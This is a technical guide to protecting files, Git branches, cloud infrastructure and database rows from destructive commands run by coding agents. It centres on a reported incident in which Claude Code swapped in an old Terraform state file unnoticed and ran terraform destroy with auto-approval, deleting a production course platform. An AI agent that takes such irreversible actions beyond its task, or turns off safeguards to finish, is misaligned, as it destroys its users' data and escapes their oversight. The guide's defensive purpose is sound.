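A written instruction is more direct. Many coding agents read a file of project instructions at the start of a session, and the user can add a few lines such as these:

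```
Delete files with trash-put, not rm.
If trash-put is missing or fails, stop and tell me.
Never run trash-empty or trash-rm.
```

The second line covers containers without a trash and disks where the utility can't move files to one. Without that line, an agent might reasonably go back to `rm` to finish the task. The third line keeps the agent from erasing the files that the first line saved.

An instruction alone doesn't prevent the model from running `rm`. The user can add a permission rule that refuses `rm`, and can let `trash-put` run without approval so that the safer command is easier to use. A refusal works best if its message names `trash-put`, because the model receives that message before it proposes its next command.

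Neither the instruction nor the rule covers deletions inside build scripts. When the agent runs `make clean`, the harness checks only that command, and the `rm -rf build` inside the makefile runs as usual. This is harmless if the next build will recreate everything in `build`, but not if somebody has saved results there. The agent can instead run `make -n clean` to print the recipe, then move the directory to the trash itself. Some makefiles call `rm` through the variable `RM`, which the caller can set to a trash command for a single run.

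A program named `rm`, placed ahead of the real one in the shell's search path, can catch these calls. Scripts then run the substitute too, so Sorhus's objection applies in full. If the substitute only prints a reminder and fails, `make clean` stops with an error. If it moves files to the trash, every temporary file from every build ends up there, and a long build that deletes its working files as it goes can fill the disk. A script that calls `/bin/rm` by its full path, or deletes files from Python, bypasses the substitute.

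## Overwriting a shared Git branch with --force-with-lease

A forced push can remove commits from a shared branch, and Git doesn't save them to a trash directory. As a safeguard, `git push --force-with-lease` overwrites the branch only if it still ends at the commit the caller expects. By default, Git infers which commit that is, and the inference can be wrong.

### Why rewriting history requires a forced push

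Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, which include the identifier of the commit before it, so nobody can edit a commit in place. `git commit --amend` corrects the latest commit by creating a new one and pointing the branch at it. `git rebase` does the same for a series of commits, usually to move them onto a newer starting point.

Rewriting commits becomes a problem once somebody has pushed the originals. Git normally accepts an update to a branch only if it is a fast-forward, meaning that the branch's current tip is an ancestor of the new one. An amended commit does not descend from the commit it replaces, so a plain `git push` fails even if nobody else has touched the branch. The developer has to force the push, which also turns off the check that would have stopped it from overwriting a colleague's new commit.

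A forced push can remove another developer's work even after careful preparation, as Git's maintainer, Hamano (2013), in *Making "git push [--force/--delete]" safer?*, pointed out. Suppose a team agrees to rewrite a shared branch, and one developer fetches the latest commits, rewrites them and forces the push. If somebody who has not heard of the plan pushes a commit in the meantime, the forced push removes it from the branch. Deleting a branch carries the same risk, because someone may push a new commit to it after a developer has checked that the main branch contains all its work.

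`--force` applies to every branch in the push, so with some settings it can overwrite branches other than the current one. A plus sign before a branch's name, as in `git push origin +feature`, forces only that branch.

### How the comparison works

Hamano proposed that the caller should be able to state where the branch is supposed to be, and that the push should fail if it has moved. Programmers call this kind of conditional overwrite compare-and-swap. In pseudocode, the rule is:

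```
current  = the commit the server reports for the branch
expected = the commit the caller named,
           or else the caller's remote-tracking branch

if expected is missing or current != expected:
    reject the push as "stale info"
else:
    ask the server to move the branch from current to new
    the server moves it only if it still stands at current
```

A remote-tracking branch is Git's local record of where a branch on the server pointed when Git last contacted the server. For the branch `feature` on the server `origin`, this record is `origin/feature`. `git fetch` downloads new commits and updates these records without changing local branches or working files.

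The first comparison runs on the caller's computer. In the code from *push --force-with-lease* (Hamano, 2013), Git compares the expected commit with the one the server has just reported and does not send the update if they differ. A dry run with `git push --dry-run --force-with-lease` can therefore detect a stale lease.

The second comparison runs on the server. According to Git's protocol manual, each request contains the branch's old and new commits, and the server checks that the branch has not moved while it was processing the request. A plain `--force` push goes through this check too, but its old commit comes from the server's report at the start of the same push, so the check covers only the time the push takes. `--force-with-lease` can extend the protection back to when the caller last looked at the branch.

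Adding `--force` to the same command, or a plus sign before the branch name, cancels the lease. Hamano wanted one option that overrode everything, and in *Less potent "--force" for "git push"* (2013) he called `--force` "the big red button to bypass all the safety". Git's tests confirm that `git push --force --force-with-lease` overwrites a branch even when the lease is stale.

`--force-with-lease` was originally called `--cas`, for "compare and swap", and then `--lockref`. Hamano explained in *"git push --cas/--lockref" renamed to "--force-with-lease"* (2013) that people found the first name too technical and disliked the second because it suggested a lock that kept others from pushing. With a lease, colleagues can still push, and if they do, the caller's forced push fails.

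The option defaults to the remote-tracking branch for convenience. Johan Herland, who took part in the original discussion, assumed that callers would usually expect that value and thought the full form was too long for the average user to remember and type. Hamano adopted the default, but in *remote.c* (2013), the change that added the option, he called the default fragile and did not yet recommend using it. The Git manual (2026) still describes every form without an explicit commit as experimental.

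### A rejected push that succeeds after a fetch

Suppose Ana and Ben share a branch called `feature`, whose latest commit is A. Ben adds commit B on top of A and pushes it. Ana has not seen B. She amends A to correct a mistake, which creates commit C, and runs:

```
git push --force-with-lease origin feature
```

The table shows where each copy of the branch stands after each step.

| Step | Server's `feature` | Ana's `origin/feature` | Ana's own `feature` |
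|---|---|---|---|
| Both start from the same commit | A | A | A |
| Ben pushes B | B | A | A |
| Ana amends A into C | B | A | C |
| Ana pushes, and Git rejects the push | B | A | C |
| Ana's editor fetches in the background | B | B | C |
| Ana repeats the push, and Git accepts it | C | C | C |

On the first attempt, Git expects A but the server reports B, so the push fails and Git prints:

```
! [rejected]  feature -> feature (stale info)
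```

A few minutes later, Ana's editor runs `git fetch`. This downloads B and moves `origin/feature` to B, but nothing changes in Ana's files or on her own branch. When she repeats the command, the expected commit and the server's commit are both B. Git accepts the push and prints the following, with real identifiers in place of the letters:

```
+ B...C  feature -> feature (forced update)
```

C does not descend from B, so the branch no longer contains Ben's work. One of Git's tests runs almost the same sequence. One copy of a project pushes a commit, and a second copy that lacks the commit tries to push with a lease and fails. After the second copy fetches, the same push succeeds.

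McCutchen (2017), in *Tools that do an automatic fetch defeat "git push --force-with-lease"*, raised the problem on Git's mailing list. At the time, the editor Visual Studio Code fetched every three minutes by default, which in McCutchen's view made the lease little better than `--force`. Stefan Haller replied that the option was of limited use even without such tools, because he often ran `git fetch` himself to see what was new, and `git pull` on one branch could also update Git's records of other branches. Schindelin, another Git developer, described the same accident between two people who keep rewriting a shared branch.

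Haller argued that the option was meant to provide a guarantee, so it should never succeed wrongly, even if it sometimes failed unnecessarily. The default does not meet that standard. In *push*, Bjarmason (2017) added a warning about background fetches to the manual. The manual explains that Git can use only the remote-tracking branch to determine which commits the caller has seen and is willing to overwrite.

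### Naming the expected commit

The first repair is to record the expected commit before rewriting anything. The following commands adapt a recipe that Jeff King posted in the 2017 discussion:

```
git fetch origin
git tag base origin/feature
git log feature..base
# rewrite the branch here
git push --force-with-lease=feature:base origin feature
```

A tag is a fixed name for a commit, so a background fetch that moves `origin/feature` does not move `base`. The `git log` line lists any commits that are on the server but missing from the local branch, and it should print nothing before the rewriting starts. In Ana's case `base` would point to A, so Git would reject her push whether or not the background fetch had run.

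Ana has to create the tag before she rewrites the branch. If she created it just before her second push, it would point to B, and the push would remove Ben's commit as before. Writing `--force-with-lease=feature:origin/feature` doesn't help either, because it does the same thing as the default. King admitted that marking the starting point by hand was a pain. He considered having `git rebase` record it automatically, but could not decide which record Git should use when somebody rebases several times before pushing.

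The explicit form also works for deleting a branch. `git push --force-with-lease=feature:base origin :feature` deletes `feature` only if it still points to `base`. This addresses the second risk Hamano described. If nothing follows the colon, as in `--force-with-lease=feature:`, the push succeeds only if the branch does not exist yet.

Bjarmason's warning includes a workaround that Jakub Narębski had suggested for people whose editors fetch automatically. The user registers the same server under a second name, such as `origin-push`, and uses that name only for pushing. A background `git fetch origin` does not update the records for `origin-push`, so the lease still compares against the older state. But `git fetch --all` updates both sets of records and defeats the workaround.

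### Checking the reflog with --force-if-includes

The second repair, `--force-if-includes`, does not require the caller to record anything. It arrived in Git 2.30, whose release notes from Git acknowledge that `--force-with-lease` "can easily be misused to lose commits" by users who are careless about fetching. The caller adds it to the short form:

```
git push --force-with-lease --force-if-includes origin feature
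```

The option uses the reflog, a local log of the commits that each branch has pointed to. In *push*, Kaushik (2020) describes how Git searches the local branch's reflog for the commit at the tip of the remote-tracking branch, stopping when it finds that commit or reaches entries older than the remote-tracking branch's last update. If Git doesn't find the commit, it checks whether any of the commits it passed descends from it. If none does, Git rejects the push.

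Ana's second push would fail this test because her local branch has pointed to A and C, and neither contains B. Git would then print a hint to integrate the new changes locally, for example with `git pull`, before forcing the update.

The check shows that B was once part of Ana's local branch, but not that her new version still contains it. In one of Git's tests, a developer pulls in a colleague's commits, rewrites the branch again so that some commits drop out, and can still force the push. This is reasonable when the developer meant to drop them. But the check would also pass if Ana ran `git reset --hard origin/feature` and then moved her branch back to C without ever reading Ben's work, because B would be in the reflog.

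`--force-if-includes` has no effect without `--force-with-lease`, so `git push --force --force-if-includes` is an ordinary forced push. It also has no effect when the caller names the expected commit, as in `--force-with-lease=feature:base`. Git still compares the server's branch with `base`, but that comparison is then the only protection.

Users can turn the check on by default with the setting `push.useForceIfIncludes`, which Kaushik added along with the `--force-if-includes` option. The check then applies whenever somebody uses `--force-with-lease` without naming a commit.

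### What this means for agents that fetch by habit

A coding agent that always fetches before it pushes gets very little protection from the short form of `--force-with-lease`. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a measurement of how often agents lose commits. The following line shows the problem:

```
git fetch origin && git push --force-with-lease origin feature
```

Running `git fetch` before `git push --force-with-lease` sets the expected commit to whatever the server has at the time of the fetch. The lease can then catch only a push that arrives between the two commands, so it misses anything a colleague pushed earlier, while the agent was rewriting the branch.

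An agent can easily acquire this habit because fetching is normally safe and provides current information. Git's error messages may also encourage it. In an example from Atlassian's *Git’s push --force*, a developer rebases a branch, tries a plain push and gets a rejection that ends in "fetch first". An agent that follows this advice and then pushes with a lease has repeated Ana's second attempt. The message "stale info" could well have the same effect, since fetching is the obvious way to refresh stale information.

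Fetching after a rejection is fine if the agent reads the new commits before it pushes again. In the example, `git log A..origin/feature` shows that only B has been added to the server's branch since A. The agent can then run `git cherry-pick B`, which copies Ben's change onto C, and push with `--force-with-lease=feature:B`. The push removes the original B from the branch but keeps Ben's change.

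A user can set `push.useForceIfIncludes` in the agent's environment, which makes the short form of `--force-with-lease` safer without the agent having to add another flag. Project instructions can also require the agent to record the branch's current commit on the server before rewriting the branch and, if the push fails, to report the new commits before doing anything else.

### Refusing forced pushes on the server

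All of these options depend on the caller. The server setting `receive.denyNonFastForwards` applies regardless of the caller, but on its own it doesn't prevent somebody from deleting the branch and pushing a replacement.

Hosting services such as GitHub and GitLab let an administrator protect particular branches, or all branches whose names match a pattern such as `release/*`. By default, both services reject forced pushes to a protected branch and Git commands that delete it. The administrator can also require a review before changes reach the branch.

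Git's output shows whether the client or the server stopped a push. "Rejected" means the local Git did not send the update, as happens with a stale lease. "Remote rejected" means the server refused it, so an agent that sees this message should stop looking for a stronger flag.

Refusing forced pushes on the server is stricter than using a lease because it also blocks harmless rewrites. If Ana is the only person using `feature`, the rule would stop her from tidying its commits before asking for a review. It makes sense to protect the main and release branches on the server, and to use the safer forms of `--force-with-lease` on branches that people need to rewrite. However, an agent with an administrator's credentials may be able to remove the server's protection.

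### Recovering an overwritten commit

A forced push moves the branch but does not immediately erase the old commits. In the example, Ana's editor had already downloaded B, so she can recover it from her own copy:

```
git reflog show origin/feature
git branch rescue origin/feature@{1}
git cherry-pick rescue
git push origin feature
```

The first command lists the commits that `origin/feature` has pointed to. The most recent entry is C, from the push, and the one before it is B, from the background fetch. The second command creates a branch, `rescue`, at B, which keeps Git's clean-up from deleting it. If Ana is on `feature`, the third command copies Ben's change onto C. The last push is a fast-forward, so she doesn't need to force it.

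This recovery is possible because the fetch that defeated the lease also downloaded B to Ana's computer. If she had used plain `--force` without fetching first, her computer would not have received B, and her reflog would go straight from A to C. The push output would still show B's identifier, which she could give to Ben or to the server's administrator. The server may still hold the commit for a while, but server repositories usually have no reflog unless an administrator has turned it on.

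Ben's computer should still have B, but `git pull --rebase` can remove it from his branch too. If someone has rewritten the server's branch, that command leaves out commits that used to be there, on the assumption that the other person removed them deliberately. Ben's branch could then move to C without an error. B would still be in his reflog, but he would have to notice it was missing and look for it.

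By default, Git keeps reflog entries for such cut-off commits for 30 days. After that, its clean-up can remove the entries and eventually the commits themselves. The reflog covers only commits, so it cannot restore uncommitted edits. Each copy of a project has its own reflog, which disappears with that copy. If an agent force-pushes from a temporary container and somebody then discards the container, recovery depends on another copy that still has the commit.

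## Terraform's prevent_destroy and deletion protection in the cloud

Two settings can protect cloud resources from deletion, much as a Git server can protect a branch by rejecting every forced push, whichever flags the caller uses. Terraform's `prevent_destroy`, set in the configuration, makes Terraform refuse to delete a resource. Deletion protection is set with the cloud provider, which then refuses every request to delete the resource, including requests from outside Terraform.

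### A rule that Terraform reads while planning

`prevent_destroy` goes in a `lifecycle` block inside the resource it protects. For a database called `orders`, it looks like this:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  # size, password and other settings
  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

If a plan would delete the database, Terraform finds the setting in the database's block and returns an error. The following is the error from HashiCorp's lifecycle tutorial, shortened and with the name changed to fit this example:

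```
Error: Instance cannot be destroyed
...
Resource aws_db_instance.orders has lifecycle.prevent_destroy set, but the
plan calls for this resource to be destroyed. ...
```

The rest of the message suggests either turning the setting off, which removes the database's protection, or using the `-target` flag to limit the plan to other resources, which leaves the database alone. An agent could treat either suggestion as an instruction.

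Because the error occurs during planning, Terraform deletes nothing. The tutorial's configuration contains a server with `prevent_destroy` and a firewall rule without it. `terraform destroy` fails because of the server, and both objects still exist with the same identifiers in the tutorial's next step. One protected resource blocks the whole command, including any deletions the user wants.

HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* recommends `prevent_destroy` as a guard against accidental replacement of objects that are costly to reproduce, such as databases and storage. If an edit would force a replacement, the plan fails, so nobody has to notice the `-/+` that marks it in a long list of changes. But HashiCorp also advises using the setting sparingly because it makes some configuration changes impossible to apply. For example, a team that protects a test database has to edit the configuration each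 time it wants to clear the whole test environment.

### Deleting the block removes the protection

Terraform reads `prevent_destroy` from the configuration and does not store it in the state, its record of the infrastructure. According to HashiCorp, `create_before_destroy` is the only lifecycle rule that Terraform explicitly stores there.

Suppose somebody deletes the whole `orders` block while tidying the configuration. This also deletes the `prevent_destroy` setting that would have caused an error, so the next `terraform apply` proposes to delete the database. The plan ends with "1 to destroy", and Terraform deletes the database if someone approves. Commenting out the block has the same effect.

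HashiCorp states this limit in both the tutorial and the reference, but it is easy to underestimate. `prevent_destroy` doesn't cover HashiCorp's standard way to remove a single resource, which is to delete its block and run `terraform apply`. An agent could also delete a block by accident, for example by leaving it out when a user asks the agent to split a long configuration into several files. Renaming a block can cause the same problem, because Terraform treats the old block as deleted and the renamed one as a new resource unless the user has told it about the move.

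### Forgetting a resource instead of destroying it

Sometimes a team wants to take a database out of Terraform's management without deleting it. HashiCorp's *Remove a resource from state* tells users to replace the resource block with a `removed` block:

```
removed {
  from = aws_db_instance.orders
  lifecycle {
    destroy = false
  }
}
```

The user then deletes any references to the database elsewhere in the configuration, which `terraform validate` can help find, and runs `terraform apply`. Terraform removes the database from the state, but the database keeps running. According to IBM, this requires Terraform 1.7 or later.

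A `removed` block needs the line `destroy = false` to keep the real object. By default, according to HashiCorp's *removed block reference*, Terraform removes the resource from the state and also destroys the object. Anyone reviewing an agent's edit should therefore check for this line as well as the block.

`terraform state rm` also makes Terraform forget a resource, but HashiCorp prefers the `removed` block because the user can preview the result. `terraform state rm` doesn't change the configuration, so if the resource block is still there, the next `terraform apply` will try to create a second database.

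A database removed from Terraform's state still costs money, and Terraform no longer updates it. The user has to import it to manage it through Terraform again. Until then, no plan made from that configuration will include deleting the database, but anyone with suitable credentials can still delete it through the cloud provider.

The `removed` block does not suit people who regularly tear down and rebuild an environment but want to keep one resource, because they would have to edit the configuration each time. A reply in the forum thread *Prevent_destroy should be able to be silent. Terraform modules need persistent resources* announced the block for Terraform 1.7 but warned that the first version would probably not fully solve this problem.

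In 2026, OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform that uses the command `tofu`, added a more permanent option, which is to set `destroy = false` inside an ordinary resource block. OpenTofu's *Resource Behavior* explains that OpenTofu then forgets the object instead of destroying it when someone removes the block, runs `tofu destroy` or makes a change that requires a replacement. In that case, `tofu destroy` returns an error code to show that some objects still exist.

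OpenTofu stores this setting in the state once the user has applied it, so unlike `prevent_destroy`, it still works after somebody deletes the block. A plan that `prevent_destroy` would have blocked now succeeds, and OpenTofu stops managing the database without deleting it. If the plan replaces the database, OpenTofu also creates a new one, so the old data survives but an application may connect to the new, empty database. If a block contains both settings, `prevent_destroy` has no effect.

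HashiCorp (2026) added `destroy = false` to resource blocks in Terraform 1.16.0, released in August. The release notes do not cover whether Terraform keeps the setting after somebody deletes the block. HashiCorp's reference still lists `create_before_destroy` as the only rule that Terraform records, so a `removed` block is safer than relying on the setting to persist. Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects HashiCorp's announcements, lists two later fixes to the option, one in version 1.16.3 for its interaction with `create_before_destroy` and one in 1.17.2 for a circular dependency.

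### The same value in every environment

In Terraform, `prevent_destroy` has to be a literal `true` or `false`. HashiCorp explains that Terraform has to read lifecycle settings before it can evaluate expressions, because those settings affect the dependency graph, which determines the order in which Terraform handles resources.

This causes trouble for teams that use one module, a reusable piece of configuration, for both production and testing. They want to protect the production database but replace the test database freely. InfoQ (2026) traces requests to control the setting with a variable back to Terraform 0.7 in 2016. Users who tried this got the error "Variables may not be used here". Some kept two copies of the module, and others accepted that their test databases would be protected too.

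OpenTofu removed this restriction in version 1.12, released in May 2026. Its example declares a variable that is true by default and uses it in the resource:

```
lifecycle {
  prevent_destroy = var.prevent_destroy_database
}
```

A development environment can then set the variable to false, while production keeps the default. But anyone who can set the variable can turn the protection off. If the variable belongs to the top-level configuration, they could do this with a `-var` option on the command line, and a reviewer who looks only at edited files would not see it. For this reason, teams that use coding agents may prefer to keep a literal `true` in the production configuration.

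Terraform still has the restriction. The release notes collected by Releasebot, through version 1.17.2, list no change to `prevent_destroy`. The release candidates for 1.17.0 did allow variables in the section that specifies which providers a configuration needs, which had also required fixed values.

### Protection held by the provider

A managed database is one that a cloud provider runs for its customer, such as a database on Amazon's Relational Database Service (RDS). When the owner turns on deletion protection, the provider stores the setting with the database. While the setting is on, the provider returns an error for any request to delete the database, whether the request comes from Terraform, a script, the provider's website or its command-line program.

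This protection stays in place after a careless edit to the Terraform configuration. If somebody deletes the `orders` block, Terraform plans the deletion and sends the request, but the provider rejects it. The table compares the two safeguards, assuming the database has only one of them.

| Route to deletion | With `prevent_destroy` | With deletion protection at the provider |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform destroy` | The plan fails, and Terraform deletes nothing | The provider refuses to delete the database, but Terraform may delete other resources |
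| Removing the block, then `terraform apply` | No protection | The provider refuses |
| A direct request to the provider | No protection, because Terraform is not involved | The provider refuses |
| An edit that forces a replacement | The plan fails | The provider refuses the deletion, so the replacement fails partway |

The provider's protection covers all four routes, but it acts later, when Terraform sends the delete request. A plan can therefore list the database for deletion without any warning. By the time the provider refuses, Terraform may already have deleted servers and load balancers that had no protection. Under `create_before_destroy`, Terraform creates the new database first, so a refused deletion can also leave two databases running.

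It makes sense to use both settings because `prevent_destroy` stops a bad plan before it affects anything, and the provider's protection covers deletions that Terraform's rule misses. Neither protects the rows inside the database from a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause.

The two settings also differ in who can turn them off. Anyone who can edit the configuration can remove `prevent_destroy`, and coding agents usually can because their work includes editing files. To turn off the provider's protection, an account must send the provider a request and have permission to change the database. An administrator can withhold that permission from the agent's account. But an agent with the owner's full credentials can turn off the protection with one command and delete the database with the next.

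### How Grigorev lost a production platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering and machine learning. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* In February 2026, Claude Code deleted his course platform while working on a different website. Grigorev describes how it happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

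He wanted to move the website for another project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Terraform already managed the course platform there, and he decided to add the new site to the same configuration to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he told it to go ahead.

The trouble started at about 10 p.m. on February 26. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. He let Claude Code run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` without reviewing the plan himself. Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, so it began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked the agent about it and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

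He then told Claude to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line program and delete only those. While Claude worked, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer as an archive and pointed Claude to it so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. Without Grigorev noticing, Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production platform.

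The agent then said that it could not finish the clean-up with the AWS program and would run `terraform destroy` instead. It argued that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he did not stop the agent. According to his timeline, the agent used automatic approval, so Terraform did not prompt for confirmation.

The explanation would have been reasonable before the agent unpacked the archive, when the state should have contained only what Terraform had just created and `terraform destroy` would have removed the duplicates. With the old state in place, the same command applied to the production platform. The small setup mistake on a new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) attributes the loss, had produced only duplicates. The deletion became possible when the agent replaced the state file, and nobody checked the list of resources before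 Terraform acted on it.

At about 11 p.m., Grigorev found that the course platform was down. Terraform had deleted the database, the private network, the cluster that ran the application, the load balancers and the machine used to access the network. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS had also deleted all of the database's automated snapshots, the backups Grigorev had expected to use. The event log showed that AWS had made a snapshot at 2 a.m. that day, but he could not open it.

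Around midnight, he upgraded to a support plan that promised a reply within an hour for production failures, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS replied in about 40 minutes. Its support staff confirmed that the database and its snapshots were gone from his account, but found one snapshot on their side that he could not see. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, they passed the problem to an internal team.

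AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion, and Grigorev created a new database from it. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. While he waited, he rebuilt the rest of the platform with Terraform, which he found fairly quick, but he had to consider that the data might be permanently lost. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups whose recovery he had not fully tested.

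### Which of his protections would have stopped it

Grigorev turned on deletion protection afterwards in both the Terraform configuration and AWS. Either would very probably have saved the database. He does not name the Terraform setting, but `prevent_destroy` would have worked. His first plan proposed to create infrastructure that already existed, so the configuration on the new computer must have included the production resources. If the database's block had contained `prevent_destroy`, `terraform destroy` would have failed during planning, and the servers and network would have survived too.

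If Grigorev had turned on only the deletion protection in AWS, the platform might still have gone down, because Terraform could have deleted the load balancers and other unprotected parts before AWS refused to delete the database. But he would have kept the data and avoided the day-long wait for a snapshot.

Before the agent turned to Terraform, it was deleting resources directly through AWS. If it had mistaken the production database for a duplicate at that stage, the AWS protection would still have applied, but `prevent_destroy` would have had no effect.

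He also moved the Terraform state to S3, Amazon's file storage service, so that it no longer depends on one computer. This would have prevented the accident at the start, since Terraform would have had a record of the existing infrastructure and created no duplicates to clean up. But it does not make `terraform destroy` safer, because the command would target the production platform when run from any computer connected to the shared state.

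Grigorev's new backups would have made the deletion much less serious, though they would not have prevented it. He now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, including copies in S3 with versioning, which preserves earlier versions of deleted files. Every night at about 3 a.m., an automated job builds a new database from the latest AWS backup. The job runs a simple query to check that the database works, then stops it so he pays only for storage. The previous day's copy is deleted only after this check. If he lost the main database at 11 p.m. again, he could start the latest copy and lose about 21 hours of submissions at most.

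The strictest change is that Claude Code can no longer run Terraform commands or write files in this work. Grigorev generates a plan, reads it and runs the commands himself. This would probably have prevented the loss, because a plan for the final command would have listed the production database for deletion, and he had already noticed the earlier mistake from a list of resources. However, it depends on him reading every plan carefully, including the ones that look routine.

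He acknowledges that both kinds of deletion protection can still be turned off from the command line. He is also considering separate AWS accounts for development and production. If the agent had only had credentials for a development account, AWS would have refused its requests to delete the course platform, even with the wrong state file.

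## Soft deletion in databases and hosting services

Grigorev got his database back only because AWS still had a snapshot that he could not see. Soft deletion keeps data recoverable more dependably. It marks the data as deleted, or schedules the deletion for later, whereas a hard delete removes the data itself. Developers build soft deletion into their applications' tables, and some hosting services apply it to whole disks and projects.

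### A users table with a deletion mark

The usual method is to add a column called `deleted_at` to each table whose rows people may want back. The column is empty (`NULL`) for a live row and holds the time of deletion for a deleted one. In PostgreSQL, a small table of users could look like this:

```
CREATE TABLE users (
  id         integer PRIMARY KEY,
  email      text NOT NULL UNIQUE,
  deleted_at timestamptz
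);
```

When Ana, who is user 1, closes her account, the application updates her row instead of deleting it:

```
UPDATE users SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 1;
```

Her row is still in the table, so every query that should return only current users has to filter it out. To restore the account, the application clears the mark:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;
UPDATE users SET deleted_at = NULL WHERE id = 1;
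```

Some applications mark deleted rows with a true-or-false column instead of a timestamp. A timestamp is more useful because it also shows when a row was deleted, which matters when somebody wants to clear out old rows.

### A deleted row that blocks a new one

The word `UNIQUE` in the table's definition makes PostgreSQL reject a second row with the same email address, even if the first row is marked as deleted. Suppose Ana signs up again a month later with `ana@example.com`. The application finds no live user with that address and tries to insert a new row, but PostgreSQL returns a duplicate-key error because the old row is still in the table.

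A partial unique index fixes this. It enforces uniqueness only among the rows that meet a condition:

```
ALTER TABLE users DROP CONSTRAINT users_email_key;
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX users_email_live
  ON users (email) WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;
```

Ana can now register, and the table holds two rows with her address:

| id | email | deleted_at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ana@example.com | 2026-09-01 |
| 7 | ana@example.com | (empty) |

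But if support staff later try to restore row 1, PostgreSQL rejects the update because two live rows would share an address. Hall's *The hard truth about soft deletion* lists this conflict among the problems developers have to plan for. They could, for example, merge the two accounts or restore the old one under a different address.

### Deletions that bypass the mark

Software libraries can automate much of this. Paranoia, a Ruby library, turns an application's deletions into updates and adds the filter to its queries. However, a coding agent may connect to the database directly with `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line program. If it then runs `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 1`, it bypasses the library and PostgreSQL removes the row.

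Developers can close this gap by moving the logic into the database. Evil Martians' *Soft deletion with PostgreSQL* uses a rule, which makes PostgreSQL rewrite one kind of query as another. For the users table, the rule would be:

```
CREATE RULE soft_deletion AS ON DELETE TO users
DO INSTEAD UPDATE users SET deleted_at = now()
WHERE id = old.id AND deleted_at IS NULL;
```

With this rule in place, a direct `DELETE` only marks the row as deleted. Developers can add a view (a stored query that behaves like a table) to show applications only the unmarked rows.

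Under the rule, PostgreSQL reports `DELETE 0` because it has not deleted anything. Dashbit's *Soft deletes with Ecto and PostgreSQL* warns that Ecto, a database library for the Elixir language, treats the zero as a missing record and raises an error by default. A coding agent might also mistake the zero for a failure and try a more forceful command. The table's owner can turn the rule off with `ALTER TABLE users DISABLE RULE soft_deletion`, so it gives little protection against an agent that has the owner's account.

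Microsoft's *Enable Soft Delete in Azure SQL* (2026) recommends soft deletion especially where an AI agent has access to the database, and uses permissions to enforce it. In its example, a to-do application's account can read, insert and update rows but cannot run `DELETE` on the table. To remove an item, the account calls a stored procedure that marks it as deleted. Row-level security, which controls the rows each account can see, then hides the item from the application's account. That account cannot restore the item, because it cannot update a row it cannot see, but an administrator can.

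The account can still destroy data because it has permission to update. `UPDATE dbo.Todos SET Title = ''` would blank the title of every visible item, and a deletion mark does not preserve the old values.

Marking rows as deleted also doesn't protect against losing the whole table. `DROP TABLE users` removes live and marked rows together, and `TRUNCATE users` empties the table without triggering the rule for `DELETE`. In PostgreSQL, an account that doesn't own a table normally cannot drop it, so it makes sense to give an agent such an account. If the table is dropped anyway, the data has to be restored from a backup.

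### Related rows and forgotten filters

Most tables refer to others. An `orders` table, for instance, may have a foreign key, a column that must match an existing user. Developers can set the key to cascade, so that deleting a user also deletes that user's orders. Soft deletion breaks this arrangement, because a cascade runs only when a row is actually deleted. In Evil Martians' example, the database marked a user as deleted, but his two orders stayed live. The article adds a second rule that marks a user's orders as deleted whenever somebody marks the user.

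Hall describes the opposite problem in Ruby on Rails, a web framework. If the users table has soft deletion but the orders table does not, deleting a user can mark the user as deleted but permanently delete their orders. Restoring the user then does not bring back the order history.

Restoring related rows is also harder than marking them as deleted. Suppose a customer deletes one order in March and closes the account in June, which marks the remaining orders as deleted. If the application later restores the account and clears the mark on every order, it also brings back the one from March. If the marks are timestamps, the application can restore only the orders marked in June, provided that closing the account didn't overwrite the March timestamp. A true-or-false column doesn't allow this because it doesn't record when each order was deleted.

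Forgetting to filter out deleted rows can also be costly. In Ruby Weekly's *The Day Soft Deletes Caused Chaos*, a developer describes an accident at a company that sold event tickets. Buyers could claim a seat for five minutes while they paid, and a background program later deleted expired claims and released the seats. The developer removed the line of code that turned on Paranoia, intending to store deleted claims in a separate collection, but this also removed the automatic filter. The program began to process claims already marked as deleted, including those for seats that people had paid for, and put the seats back on sale. The company had to refund hundreds of double bookings. The developer now contributes to a tool that records database changes, which the article recommends as an alternative, but the explanation of the accident does not depend on that recommendation.

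### Purging and the duty to erase

Marked rows accumulate until somebody purges them, which means hard-deleting those older than a set limit:

```
DELETE FROM users
WHERE deleted_at < now() - interval '90 days';
```

If orders still refer to these soft-deleted users, PostgreSQL blocks the purge unless the foreign key cascades or the job deletes the orders first. Alex B suspects in *The challenges of soft delete* that many projects never choose a retention period or schedule a purge, because old soft-deleted rows are easy to ignore.

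Relying on soft deletion alone for personal data can break the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have an organization erase their personal data. Setting `deleted_at` on a user's row does not erase the data, because the user's email address is still in the table and an administrator can read it. The organization has to delete the row or replace the details that identify the user, unless it has a legal reason to keep them.

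The rule that protects against direct deletions can also block a purge. It rewrites the purge as an update to rows not yet marked as deleted, so the purge matches nothing and the personal data stays, without an error. The purge job has to turn off the rule before it runs and turn it back on afterwards, as Dashbit does for real deletions. A purge is also a destructive command, like emptying the trash, and an agent that clears "dead rows" to save space makes all of them unrecoverable.

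### Moving deleted rows to an archive table

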